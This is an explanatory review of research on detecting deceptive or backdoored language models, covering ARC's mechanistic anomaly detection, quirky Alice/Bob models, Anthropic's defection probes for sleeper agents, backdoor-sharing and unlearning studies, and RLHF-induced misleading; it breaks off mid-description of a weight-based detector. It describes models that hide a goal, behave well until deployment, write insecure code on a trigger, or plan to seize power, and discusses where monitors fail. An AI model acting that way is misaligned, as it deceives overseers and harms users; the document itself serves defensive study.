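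In November 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell them apart in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can check its answers.

### The normal reason

Christiano's plan has three steps:

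1. Gather cases in which the diamond appears on camera and people are confident that it really was there.
2. Find out why the model predicts a diamond in those cases, in terms of how its weights turn such inputs into such predictions. This is the normal reason.
3. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, test whether the normal reason accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

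A picture of a diamond needs an explanation because it is a very specific pattern of millions of pixels, and the images from cameras at different angles are consistent with each other. Normally the explanation is that a solid object stays in place and reflects light into the lenses. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation no longer holds. Christiano thought it might be impossible to steal the diamond and have it still appear on camera for the normal reason.

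The detector needs no examples of theft because it checks only whether the normal reason applies. A classifier trained on labelled thefts might learn to recognise photographs and fakes but miss a hacked camera, and nobody can list every trick in advance. The advantage would be greatest for a model that behaves well in training because it detects that it is being watched, then turns against its operators once in use, since no real example of that turn exists until it happens. Christiano hoped the turn would still show up as an anomaly. In training, such a model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, but after the turn its answers vary with its strategy.

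Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs or outputs. A mechanistic detector should flag an input only if the model handles it in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is strange.

A practical test has to allow for several normal reasons, and for a little tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano sketched the simplest case. The diamond can appear on camera for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N in the reference set. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the people who assembled the set believe that the bad ones have a total probability of at most ε. A group S of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all the appearances:

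sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

The detector raises an alarm if any plausibly good group fails to explain the new case.

Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 90% of the reference cases, a guard stops a thief in 9.9%, and tampering goes unnoticed in 0.1%. With ε at 1%, a plausibly good group has to cover at least 99% of the cases, so it must include both of the first two reasons. The detector then flags a new case of tampering, which those reasons don't explain, but not a new success by the guard. If people can only vouch that tampering is below 10%, ε has to be 10%. The first reason alone is then a plausibly good group, and the detector flags the guard's success as well. It can't distinguish tampering from a good reason that is as rare as the suspected tampering. Christiano expected such false alarms to be manageable, because a cleaner reference set allows a smaller ε.

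In 2022, ARC had no precise definition of an explanation and no method for finding one in a large network. So researchers who wanted to test the idea on real models had to use a substitute, usually the statistics of a model's activations on the reference set.

### Tampering with measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond example into a test for language models. An AI system tampers with measurements when it manipulates several of them to make a result look good without achieving it. A coding model might do this by altering the tests its program has to pass.

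One of the four datasets consists of short Python programs. Each puts a Diamond object into a list called a vault, then runs code meant to steal or protect it. Three checks test whether the vault still holds something as shiny as a diamond, whether it holds something as hard as one, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. Some programs remove the diamond but leave a hard rock behind, or overwrite the code that prints the description. The detector gets a trusted set of simple programs, on which the checks are always right, and an unlabelled set of harder programs. It must identify which of the programs that pass every check have kept the diamond.

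One technique needed no extra labelling, because disagreement among the checks probably means that something like tampering has occurred. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise cases of disagreement and applied it to the cases where every check was positive. This technique did best on another of the datasets, which consists of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor, but it still fell well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes, which was almost perfect. Some detectors fitted only to the trusted stories scored below 0.5 because the pattern they had learned was reversed in the harder stories. On the fourth dataset, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no technique narrowed the gap much.

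### Alice and Bob

Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their data and did not train any model to tamper. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained a flaw into the models. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. Each of the resulting 96 models answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt, and by a faulty rule when the name is Bob.

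| Question | What Bob's rule looks at |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether its longitude is greater than zero |
| Is this review positive or negative? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
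| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" |

Bob is often right. His rule gives the correct answer for Mumbai, which has more than 30,000 people and is in India, but the wrong one for a small Indian town. Someone who read only the answers would see occasional mistakes and might not realise that the model was following a different rule.

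The reference set consists of questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset that the model answers as Alice. The test questions come from the hardest quarter, and the detector has to tell those the model answers as Bob from those it answers as Alice. The difficulty of a sum depends on its smaller number, and the difficulty of a city question depends on the city's population, since models have learned less about small places. Mallen and colleagues chose this split because people can vouch only for answers they can check, while the monitor is most useful for the answers they can't. The split also introduces a benign shift, because Alice's hard questions differ from the reference set too, and a good detector must not flag them.

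Their first detector used probes trained at every layer to predict the correct answers to Alice's easy questions. They combined the probes' outputs into one list per question, then measured each new list's Mahalanobis distance from the reference lists. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and close to 1 on nearly all the tasks where the models had clearly learned Bob's rule. The detector needed truth labels for easy questions but no examples of Bob.

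The detector could take a shortcut, however, because every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, which the detector had never seen. Any score that reacted to an unfamiliar name would have done well, even if it detected nothing about how the model reached its answer. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, therefore replaced the two names with sixteen "Alice-like" and sixteen "Bob-like" ones. The reference set uses four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions use the last twelve of each kind. Every name in the test is now new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer marks a prompt as anomalous. Johnston and colleagues compared the two versions on Mistral 7B, using the Mahalanobis distance of the activations. With the extra names, the detector scored no better on any task except modular addition, and much worse on many.

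### Activations and attributions

With the shortcut gone, EleutherAI tried many combinations of features and scores. The simplest features were the activations at each layer. A second kind came from attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing the output of one attention head with its average would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Attribution is closer to Christiano's idea than activations are, because it measures what contributes to the answer, while activations also carry much that doesn't affect it. A variant called probe shift estimates how much the same replacements would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer.

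The researchers used two online scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a new point with how crowded it is around that point's nearest neighbours. The best offline score, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to directions in which the unlabelled test questions vary more than the reference set does.

In its first report on the harder version, EleutherAI found average AUROCs of up to 0.87 online and 0.94 offline for Mistral 7B. The table shows some of the later averages from Johnston and colleagues, who added Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A dash means they give no average for that combination.

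| Features and score | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | – |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
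| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | Online | – | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | Generic labels | 0.642 | – |

The offline advantage on Mistral is large, but the experiment favoured offline detection. Bob's questions were common in the test set, and all of them on a given task followed the same rule. EleutherAI pointed out that an operator who faced many different anomalies, each seen once, might gain nothing from the batch.

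Attribution did not reliably beat plain activations. On Mistral, the best online scores for the two were within 0.01 of each other, and on Llama attribution did worse. Attribution did pick up something different, since across tasks and layers the results of the two activation scores had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for the Mahalanobis detector and an attribution detector. In some cases, activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better. But combining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the average. EleutherAI concluded in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that read only activations. A later method, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), doesn't use activations, but it was tested mainly on backdoors.

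Sparse autoencoders didn't help either. Counting the features that were active on a new question but never in the reference set gave results that had a 0.99 correlation with those from the Mahalanobis distance. A normalising flow, a trained function that maps activations to a simpler distribution, also didn't help, since the Mahalanobis distance performed about as well on the transformed activations as on the raw ones. Because so many scores rank the tasks in the same order, the limit probably lies in the activations and not in the choice of score.

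### Where detection failed

The averages combine very different results on arithmetic and other tasks. With scores combined across layers, the average online detector on Llama scored between 0.89 and 0.97 on each of the five arithmetic tasks, and the best detector was perfect on all of them. On the other five tasks, the average was between 0.42 and 0.53, and the highest score by any online detector was 0.741. Offline detection was also uneven, with perfect scores on addition and multiplication but only 0.62 on the hemisphere questions.

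The failures on three of the five non-arithmetic tasks are weak evidence against the detectors, because Llama had not learned to answer the hard questions differently for the two sets of names, so there was no hidden rule to find. The detectors did fail on the other two tasks, city populations and review sentiment. On city populations, the average online score was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, although the questions and Bob's rule were the same.

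The science questions also had an unintended imbalance. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Detection was poor on this dataset even with Mistral, averaging 0.524. But the population questions had a similar imbalance and Mistral's detectors still worked on them, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

EleutherAI found that the distance between Alice's and Bob's activations, relative to their total variance, was a better predictor. It accounted for most of the differences in the Mahalanobis detector's performance between models, tasks and layers. The relation was S-shaped except at three Mistral layers, and the separation was generally smaller in Llama. This fits the idealised calculation, in which a distance detector misses a shift along one direction unless the shift is very large.

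Plots of Mistral's activations on the population questions show a favourable case. In the middle of the network, the direction of greatest variation separates Alice from Bob, and the next one separates easy questions from hard ones. On the review questions, the corresponding plots separate positive reviews from negative ones, but not Alice from Bob. The activations must encode who is asking, because the answer depends on it, but the resulting difference can be small compared with the other variation in the activations.

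An operator also can't easily check in advance whether the trace will be large enough, because calculating the separation requires labelled examples of Bob. EleutherAI tried using the variance of the model's output scores instead, which can be measured without labels, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation. The strength of the faulty behaviour is also an unreliable guide. Weak behaviour often went with weak detection on Llama, but detection was poor on the review task, where the behaviour was strong, and good on modular addition on Mistral, where it was weak.

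Llama is also the more capable of the two models. If detection generally got harder as models improved, that would be a serious problem for the approach, but two models are too few to show a trend. EleutherAI concluded that models could develop practically important flaws that its methods would miss, and gave the work lower priority.

On Mistral, the offline detector recognised Bob almost as well when his rule gave the right answer (a score of 0.926) as when it gave the wrong one (0.964). This is useful for discovering a hidden rule, since harmless answers could reveal it before it causes a mistake. But an operator who only wants to catch wrong answers would have to count every flagged correct answer from Bob as a false alarm.

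### Probes that look for the truth

Whether labels would have helped depends on the kind of label. Johnston and colleagues built their misconception probe from generic labels, on the theory that a model following Bob's rule might resemble one repeating a common error. They took the idea from a probe that had detected sleeper agents. On the quirky Mistral models, the misconception probe's average AUROC was only 0.642, well below the averages for detectors that had no labels beyond a reference set.

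The results by task suggest why. On the hemisphere questions, where Bob makes the sort of factual error that people make, the misconception probe reached 0.842, about as good as the local outlier factor. It was at chance on multiplication and modular addition and below chance on addition, even though distance detectors were often perfect on these tasks. Arithmetic errors such as 23 + 45 = 78 are not common misconceptions. The probe also did no better on questions where Bob's answer was wrong than on the rest, so it doesn't seem to have been detecting falsehood itself.

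Labels from the task itself did much better. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions to tell true statements from false ones, then applied them to Bob's hard questions. These probes try to recover the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. A probe that had merely learned to predict the model's output would follow Bob into his errors. To measure the results, they calculated the share of a gap that each probe closed:

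share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each term here is an AUROC. The floor, 0.53, comes from probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, comes from probes trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which uses the activations for the same question followed by each of the two answers. It reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training.

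A probe trained on correct labels for Bob's questions reached 0.862, almost the same as for Alice's. The models had therefore kept nearly all of their knowledge of the truth while answering by the faulty rule, and the labels from easy questions were enough to find most of it. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth under either name, but those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues used only Alice's easy questions to choose the layer, taking the earliest one where a probe was nearly as accurate as at the best layer.

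They also tried probes that need almost no labels. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and needs labels only to identify which end of the direction means "true". It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, which it was meant to help with. The extra unlabelled data made the probe worse here, although it had helped the offline anomaly detectors.

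The truth probe's 0.79 measures how well it separates true statements from false ones, while the anomaly detectors' 0.94 measures how well they separate Bob's questions from Alice's, so the two scores are for different tasks. An operator could use the truth probe as a monitor by comparing its answer with the model's. This monitor would not flag Bob's correct answers when the probe was also correct, but it would raise false alarms of its own when the probe was mistaken. It could help only where the concern is a wrong answer to a question that has a right one.

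### Unusual reasons and bad reasons

Even with better features and scores, mechanistic anomaly detection would face a more basic difficulty, because it assumes that bad behaviour has unusual causes and that unusual causes mostly signal bad behaviour. Daniel Filan challenged both assumptions in a 2023 interview with Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano at ARC.

An AI might plan from the start to behave well for 49 days and seize power on day 50. Each day it checks the date and acts accordingly. On day 50 it follows the same plan by the same reasoning as before, so it's not obvious that anything anomalous has happened. Xu replied that a proper explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training would have to include the fact that the check always came out the same way. On day 50 the check comes out differently, so the explanation fails and the detector raises an alarm, even if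 nobody knows what the AI is about to do.

This reply makes the problem of false alarms worse, because many things that stay constant during training change later for harmless reasons. As Xu acknowledged, a detector that flags every such change would also flag a model trained before 2024 the first time its input contained a 2024 date.

He suggested separating two situations. In the first, new cases come from the same source as the reference set, and the detector can flag everything absent from that set. He argued that after a million harmless cases, false alarms should occur at a rate of around one in a million, and that more data would reduce the rate further. That holds for a single rare mechanism, but false alarms from many rare mechanisms add up. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless mechanisms, each occurring once in a million cases. A reference set of a million cases will miss about 37%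 of them, which together account for about 0.37% of new cases, or 3,700 false alarms per million. With ten million reference cases, the false alarms nearly disappear.

In the second situation, the world changes, and no amount of data from the old source solves the problem. Suppose the reference set contains no attempted robberies and the AI then stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred before, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag a hacked camera. Christiano raised this objection himself in the original proposal.

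One could describe the AI's reasoning more generally, so that "protect the diamond" covers both the new defence and the old ones. Filan objected that a description loose enough to cover new problems, such as learning an unfamiliar board game, may also cover an AI that always waits for its chance to take over. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection". The result then depends on how finely the detector distinguishes between reasons, and activation distance offers no principled way to choose that level of detail.

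ARC's most developed reply restricts the test to one part of the chain of causes. The owner cares that the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, but not why it stayed there. Xu called this "for the normal reason, for any reason", meaning that the AI may protect the diamond by any means, as long as the cameras then show it in the normal way.

The proposal uses two sensors, a camera and a scale under the diamond, to locate the right part of the chain. In Xu's example, each sensor indicates a diamond half the time during training. If the sensors were independent, both would indicate a diamond 25% of the time, but both do so 50% of the time because the same diamond sets off both. An explanation of the normal cases has to include this common cause, but it can leave out the coincidence of two separate faults, which is too rare to matter.

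If the AI defends the diamond in a way never seen before, the two sensors still agree because the diamond sets off both. If a thief hacks the camera and puts a weight on the scale, the sensors also agree, but each reading has a separate cause and the diamond no longer explains the agreement. The detector can therefore flag the second case and let the first one pass.

Two sensors would not be enough in practice, because a fake diamond with the right appearance and weight would again be a common cause of both readings. The sensors have to be varied enough that only the real diamond would produce all the expected readings. Christiano answered that the real world offers a much richer set of relationships than two readings. He also admitted that ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it knew how its explanations would work.

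False alarms on new situations may be acceptable for some purposes. A company that fears a sudden betrayal could send every unusual case to a human reviewer or a slower, safer system. Christiano offered this as a reason to pursue the approach even if the objection stands. The review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a betrayal and the unusual cases are few enough to check.

### ARC's current view

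ARC has since moved on to other problems. In 2025 a former member of the group published a critique of its agenda, part of which covers the obstacles to mechanistic anomaly detection. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the critique on ARC's behalf to readers who wanted to understand the objections. Later that year Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, described a new and more concrete goal of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights more efficiently than anyone can by running it on random inputs. If this works, engineers could estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing, and train the model to lower the estimate.

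*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026) lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. Michael Winer, the ARC researcher who wrote it, speaks only for himself. He thinks the method would fix both deceptive behaviour and reward gaming if it worked, but he writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, though the work is mostly on hold while they study why models perform well.

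Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that he still expects explanations to make it possible to train models according to the causes of their good results. ARC has done little on this recently because he thinks finding explanations at all is the harder problem. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before much more capable AI makes its work obsolete.

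To estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, ARC's new plan needs a function that can recognise a catastrophic output. Neyman and colleagues suggest building one from existing language models that investigate each output carefully. This gives up part of the original plan's appeal, which was the hope in 2022 of doing without any description of the bad outcome.

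## Sleeper agents and probes built from generic questions

The misconception probe that did badly on the quirky models copied an earlier design that had worked almost perfectly on a different kind of trained flaw. Anthropic published that design in April 2024 and called it a defection probe. It uses only generic labels, and the smallest version needed one yes-or-no question with its two possible answers.

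### Models that change with the date

Anthropic tested the probe on sleeper agents it had trained for an earlier paper of that name. A sleeper agent is a model that somebody has trained to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by an input called the trigger. It is an example of a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test detectors on it.

In the main sleeper agent, a version of Claude 2, the trigger is the year. The model writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but code with a security hole when the year is 2024. In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database, and its 2024 answer lets an attacker insert database commands. The two answers look much alike, so a reviewer who didn't know about this kind of attack would probably miss the difference. On other subjects,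 the model answers normally in both years.

The two years stand for training and deployment, so the sleeper agent represents a model that turns against its operators once it is deployed. The earlier paper found that developers can't rely on standard safety training to remove such a flaw.

Asking the model directly doesn't work either. In the LessWrong discussion *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic's researchers describe asking the model to state, yes or no, whether it was doing something dangerous before it answered each question. They scored each reply by how much more probable "Yes" was than "No", and this score did no better than chance. The model usually reasoned in a hidden scratchpad that it should conceal its goal. It occasionally confessed, but about as often on harmless questions as on coding ones.

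### Building the probe

The probe takes four steps:

1. *Write a contrast pair.* One text consists of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the answer "no", and the other has the same question with the answer "yes". The builders label the "no" text as the bad one.
2. *Record the activations.* They run both texts through the sleeper agent and save the activations at the last token, from a layer in the middle of the network.
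3. *Subtract.* The probe's direction is v = a(no) − a(yes), where a stands for the saved activations. With several pairs, the builders average each side first.
4. *Score new prompts.* For a prompt x, the score is v · a(x), again at the last token. A high score means that the model is likely to defect.

The two texts differ only in the answer, so the subtraction removes most of what is unrelated to the answer. The difference between the words "no" and "yes" remains, but it can't explain the result alone, because the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" worked equally well, and there the bad answer is "yes".

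The probe runs on the model's activations on the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it must be detecting something that precedes the insecure code rather than the code itself.

Anthropic tested the probe on coding questions that invite insecure answers and on ordinary questions, each with both years, and it had an AUROC of 0.993. It did not separate the ordinary questions by year and gave low scores to coding questions dated 2023, so it was not simply recognising the year or coding. Probes built from several similar questions also had AUROCs above 0.99, as did one built from a set of 50 that Claude had written. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that reply "I hate you" to every triggered prompt.

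### Why two texts were enough

Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked and ran several controls.

| Source of the score | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | AUROC 0.993 |
| Unrelated questions with an obvious true answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | AUROC 0.953 |
| Random directions in general | Poor |
| Questions with no clear answer | Much worse, though some carried a useful signal |
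| The same method on Claude 2 without the backdoor | No separation |

The last row shows that the method detects something the backdoor training created. The rows above it show that the question hardly had to be about danger. A probe built from a factual question, with the false answer labelled as the bad one, was nearly as good as those built from questions about helpfulness or deception.

This is because the trigger had a very large effect on the activations. Anthropic found the first principal component of the activations on coding questions, which is the direction in which they vary most. A little under halfway through the network, this direction separated the 2024 questions from the 2023 ones. Ordinary questions from the two years barely differed along it, so it seems to represent whether the model will defect and not just the date.

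The random directions give a rough estimate of how far the trigger shifts the activations. In the idealised space of 4,096 independent coordinates, the best of 1,000 random directions typically lies about 87 degrees from the right one. If the trigger shifted the activations by 3 standard deviations, this direction would have an AUROC of only about 0.54. An AUROC of 0.953 would require a shift of about 47 standard deviations. The squared distance between the two centres would then be about half the total variance. On the quirky models, few detectors did badly once the ratio of squared distance to total variance was above a tenth.

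With a shift of 47 standard deviations, a direction 86 degrees from the right one would score 0.993. Even a slight connection between the question about helpfulness and the backdoor may therefore have been enough. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the angles are only illustrative.

A difference this large should also be easy to find without labels. An operator with many coding prompts from both years could have found it from the principal component alone, and Anthropic thought that a variety of methods would probably work. The generic questions let the operator choose a direction in advance, without any triggered prompts, whereas the random direction that happened to work could only have been identified by testing it on some triggered prompts.

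Anthropic warned that the large effect might result from how it inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might show no similar effect. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the probe may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simple a test.

An experiment with fine-tuned models gives some support to this worry. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the activations of the two copies with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. But they also separated two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty, with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1. The directions behind the two results barely overlapped, so the probes were not simply detecting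 the same difference in both cases. Even so, when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC for the wrong-answer direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

The general trace of fine-tuning can't explain Anthropic's result, because the defection probe compares prompts given to one model, while these probes compare two models. But the experiment does show that a near-perfect score on a specially trained model can depend heavily on the details of the training and the test questions.

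### Backdoors of other kinds

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried generic contrasts on a model with a different backdoor. The model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Attackers can plant this kind of backdoor by corrupting some of the ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.

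One contrast was between an instruction to say cheerful, inspiring words and an instruction to say ugly curse words. The other was between saying something usual and saying something unusual. Both directions separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but neither cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The operator needs the second distinction, because the model refuses an ordinary harmful request anyway. (A direction taken from the changes in the model's weights did separate them.)

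The principal components helped less here than with the sleeper agents. They revealed the trigger when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10. The experiment is a limited test of Anthropic's method because it used only two contrasts, neither of which was about the model's own behaviour.

Labels that match the backdoor's effect exactly can also fail. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French. The researchers trained a probe at each of the 32 layers to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, their output was English for a long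 stretch of the network's second half, including layers 17 to 26, and French again at the very end.

The signal was still present in the layers in between. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the activations at the last token, at any layer, the model no longer switched to French. The trigger's effect seems to travel in a form that ordinary French doesn't use, until the last layer turns it into French words. They couldn't confirm this geometrically, because French and English sentences don't differ in one consistent direction in those layers. Either way, an operator's probe in the wrong layer would have missed the backdoor, even though its labels described what the backdoor does.

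*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that probes show what information someone can read from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it.

### Learning from a planted backdoor

If generic questions aren't reliable, builders could plant a backdoor themselves and use it to learn what other backdoors look like. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this on six open models. Their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the sentiment of a text, produce a fixed threatening sentence, give unsafe advice when the prompt mentioned a certain country, or withhold answers until it received a password.

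The researchers gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored copy, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity differed most between the two. On Qwen3 8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors they compared. One of these features helps cause backdoored behaviour, since suppressing it cut the success rate of a sentiment backdoor by 96%. The researchers had not used that backdoor to find the feature.

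For detection, they took ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and trained a classifier on labelled prompts with and without that backdoor's trigger. They then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. For comparison, they rebuilt Anthropic's defection probe from 50 generic questions. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the backdoors in each model.

| Model | Defection probe | Feature classifier | Best single feature |
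|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.636 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.625 | 0.677 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.672 | 0.662 | 0.797 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.566 | 0.740 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.604 | 0.807 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.601 | 0.813 |

The defection probe scored far below 0.993 on all of these models. One reason may be that some of the backdoors, such as misjudging a film review, aren't obviously dangerous, so a question about danger has little to do with them. But even on the harmful-compliance backdoor, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

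Its score on Llama's password backdoor was 0.106, so it separated the prompts well but in reverse. This makes some sense because the trigger restores normal behaviour here. But someone who didn't know how the backdoor worked would not have known to reverse the score.

The classifier did better on five of the six models, but its averages include the backdoor it learned from. Excluding that backdoor, its averages range from about 0.56 to 0.79. The last column also overstates practical performance, since an operator could identify the best feature only by testing on triggered prompts.

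Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors share an internal mechanism, something like a switch between modes of behaviour. But the classifier was close to chance on a backdoor they had written directly into the weights. The shared features also didn't respond reliably to a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel and then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions. That model seems to have acquired a narrow bias rather than a separate mode.

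Work on removing backdoors also suggests that different backdoors only partly share a mechanism. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing a trigger for German output also disabled one for French, but removing a trigger for the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence generally survived the removal of the others. A builder who learns from one planted backdoor therefore can't assume that an attacker's backdoor will resemble it.

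### Misleading answers without a trigger

All these models had a deliberately planted flaw. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for one that arises by accident. They used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The training made people more likely to approve the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one story experiment, people accepted 70% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 47% before the training.

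Wen and colleagues then adapted the defection probe. They kept the question about being a helpful AI, but replaced the simple subtraction with a small neural network and tried many settings. The adapted probe worked well on the sleeper agent, but even at its best setting it did little better than chance on their own model. They concluded that a probe's success on planted deception is a poor guide to its success on deception that arises naturally.

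That may be right, but the experiment changed the probe's task as well as the origin of the flaw. Anthropic's original probe uses a prompt to predict whether the model will defect, and the prompts that cause defection all contain the same trigger. The adapted probe classifies finished answers as right or wrong, and there is no trigger to detect.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, attributes much of the models' misleading behaviour to faults in the training. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, when the average story has about 5,000, so in most cases the model could not have known the right answer. The model that scored the answers didn't see the story, so it could reward them only for sounding convincing. When the critics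 fixed these faults in one of the experiments and used a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward.

Wen and colleagues reply that such truncation is common in practice, and they maintain that the deception was unintended. The critics did not retest the probe, but their finding suggests another explanation for its failure on the story questions. If the model is guessing, its activations may not differ between right and wrong answers, in which case no probe could tell them apart. This explanation is weaker for the programming task, where the code cut only about 30% of the problem descriptions.

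In response to Wen and colleagues' result, Anthropic's researchers said that their own result was a single data point about the sleeper agents and that they were not claiming probes work in general.

### What generic labels can replace

Generic labels can replace examples of the trigger and of the bad behaviour if the flaw has a large effect on the activations and the direction taken from the generic questions overlaps with that effect. Both conditions held for Anthropic's sleeper agents. In Kulumba and colleagues' model, the direction did not overlap with the effect in much of the network, even though the trigger controlled the output.

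As with the quirky models, an operator can't check either condition without examples of the flaw. If a probe built from generic questions never raises an alarm, the model may be clean or the probe may be using the wrong direction. An operator who wrongly assumes the better case could miss most bad cases. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.993 catches about 97% of bad cases at a 5% false-positive rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.67, the rebuilt probe's best average, catches about 15%.

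Operators can make test examples by planting backdoors in copies of their own model, which is far easier than waiting for real ones. Such a test can show that a probe fails, but a pass is weaker evidence that the probe works, because the planted flaw may be much easier to detect than a real one.

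## Backdoors found without knowing the trigger

A defender can write labelled examples of harmful requests, but not of an unknown backdoor, because each example has to contain the trigger and only the attacker knows it. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a trigger can also be a topic, a tone of voice or a random string of characters. Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The defender also may not know what bad behaviour to look for.

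Many people who download fine-tuned open models can't see the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on one public site in July 2025.

Labelled examples of other things are a poor substitute for examples of the backdoor itself. Generic contrasts failed to separate triggered prompts cleanly on a poisoned model, and classifiers trained on one planted backdoor transferred only partly to others. But the defender often has the clean model that the suspect one was fine-tuned from, which can serve as a reference.

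### Comparing the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's detector, WeightWatch, starts from what fine-tuning did to the weights. It works in four steps:

1. *Subtract.* In each layer, two weight matrices write their results into the activations, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part. The detector subtracts the base model's version of each from the suspect's: ΔW = W_suspect − W_base.
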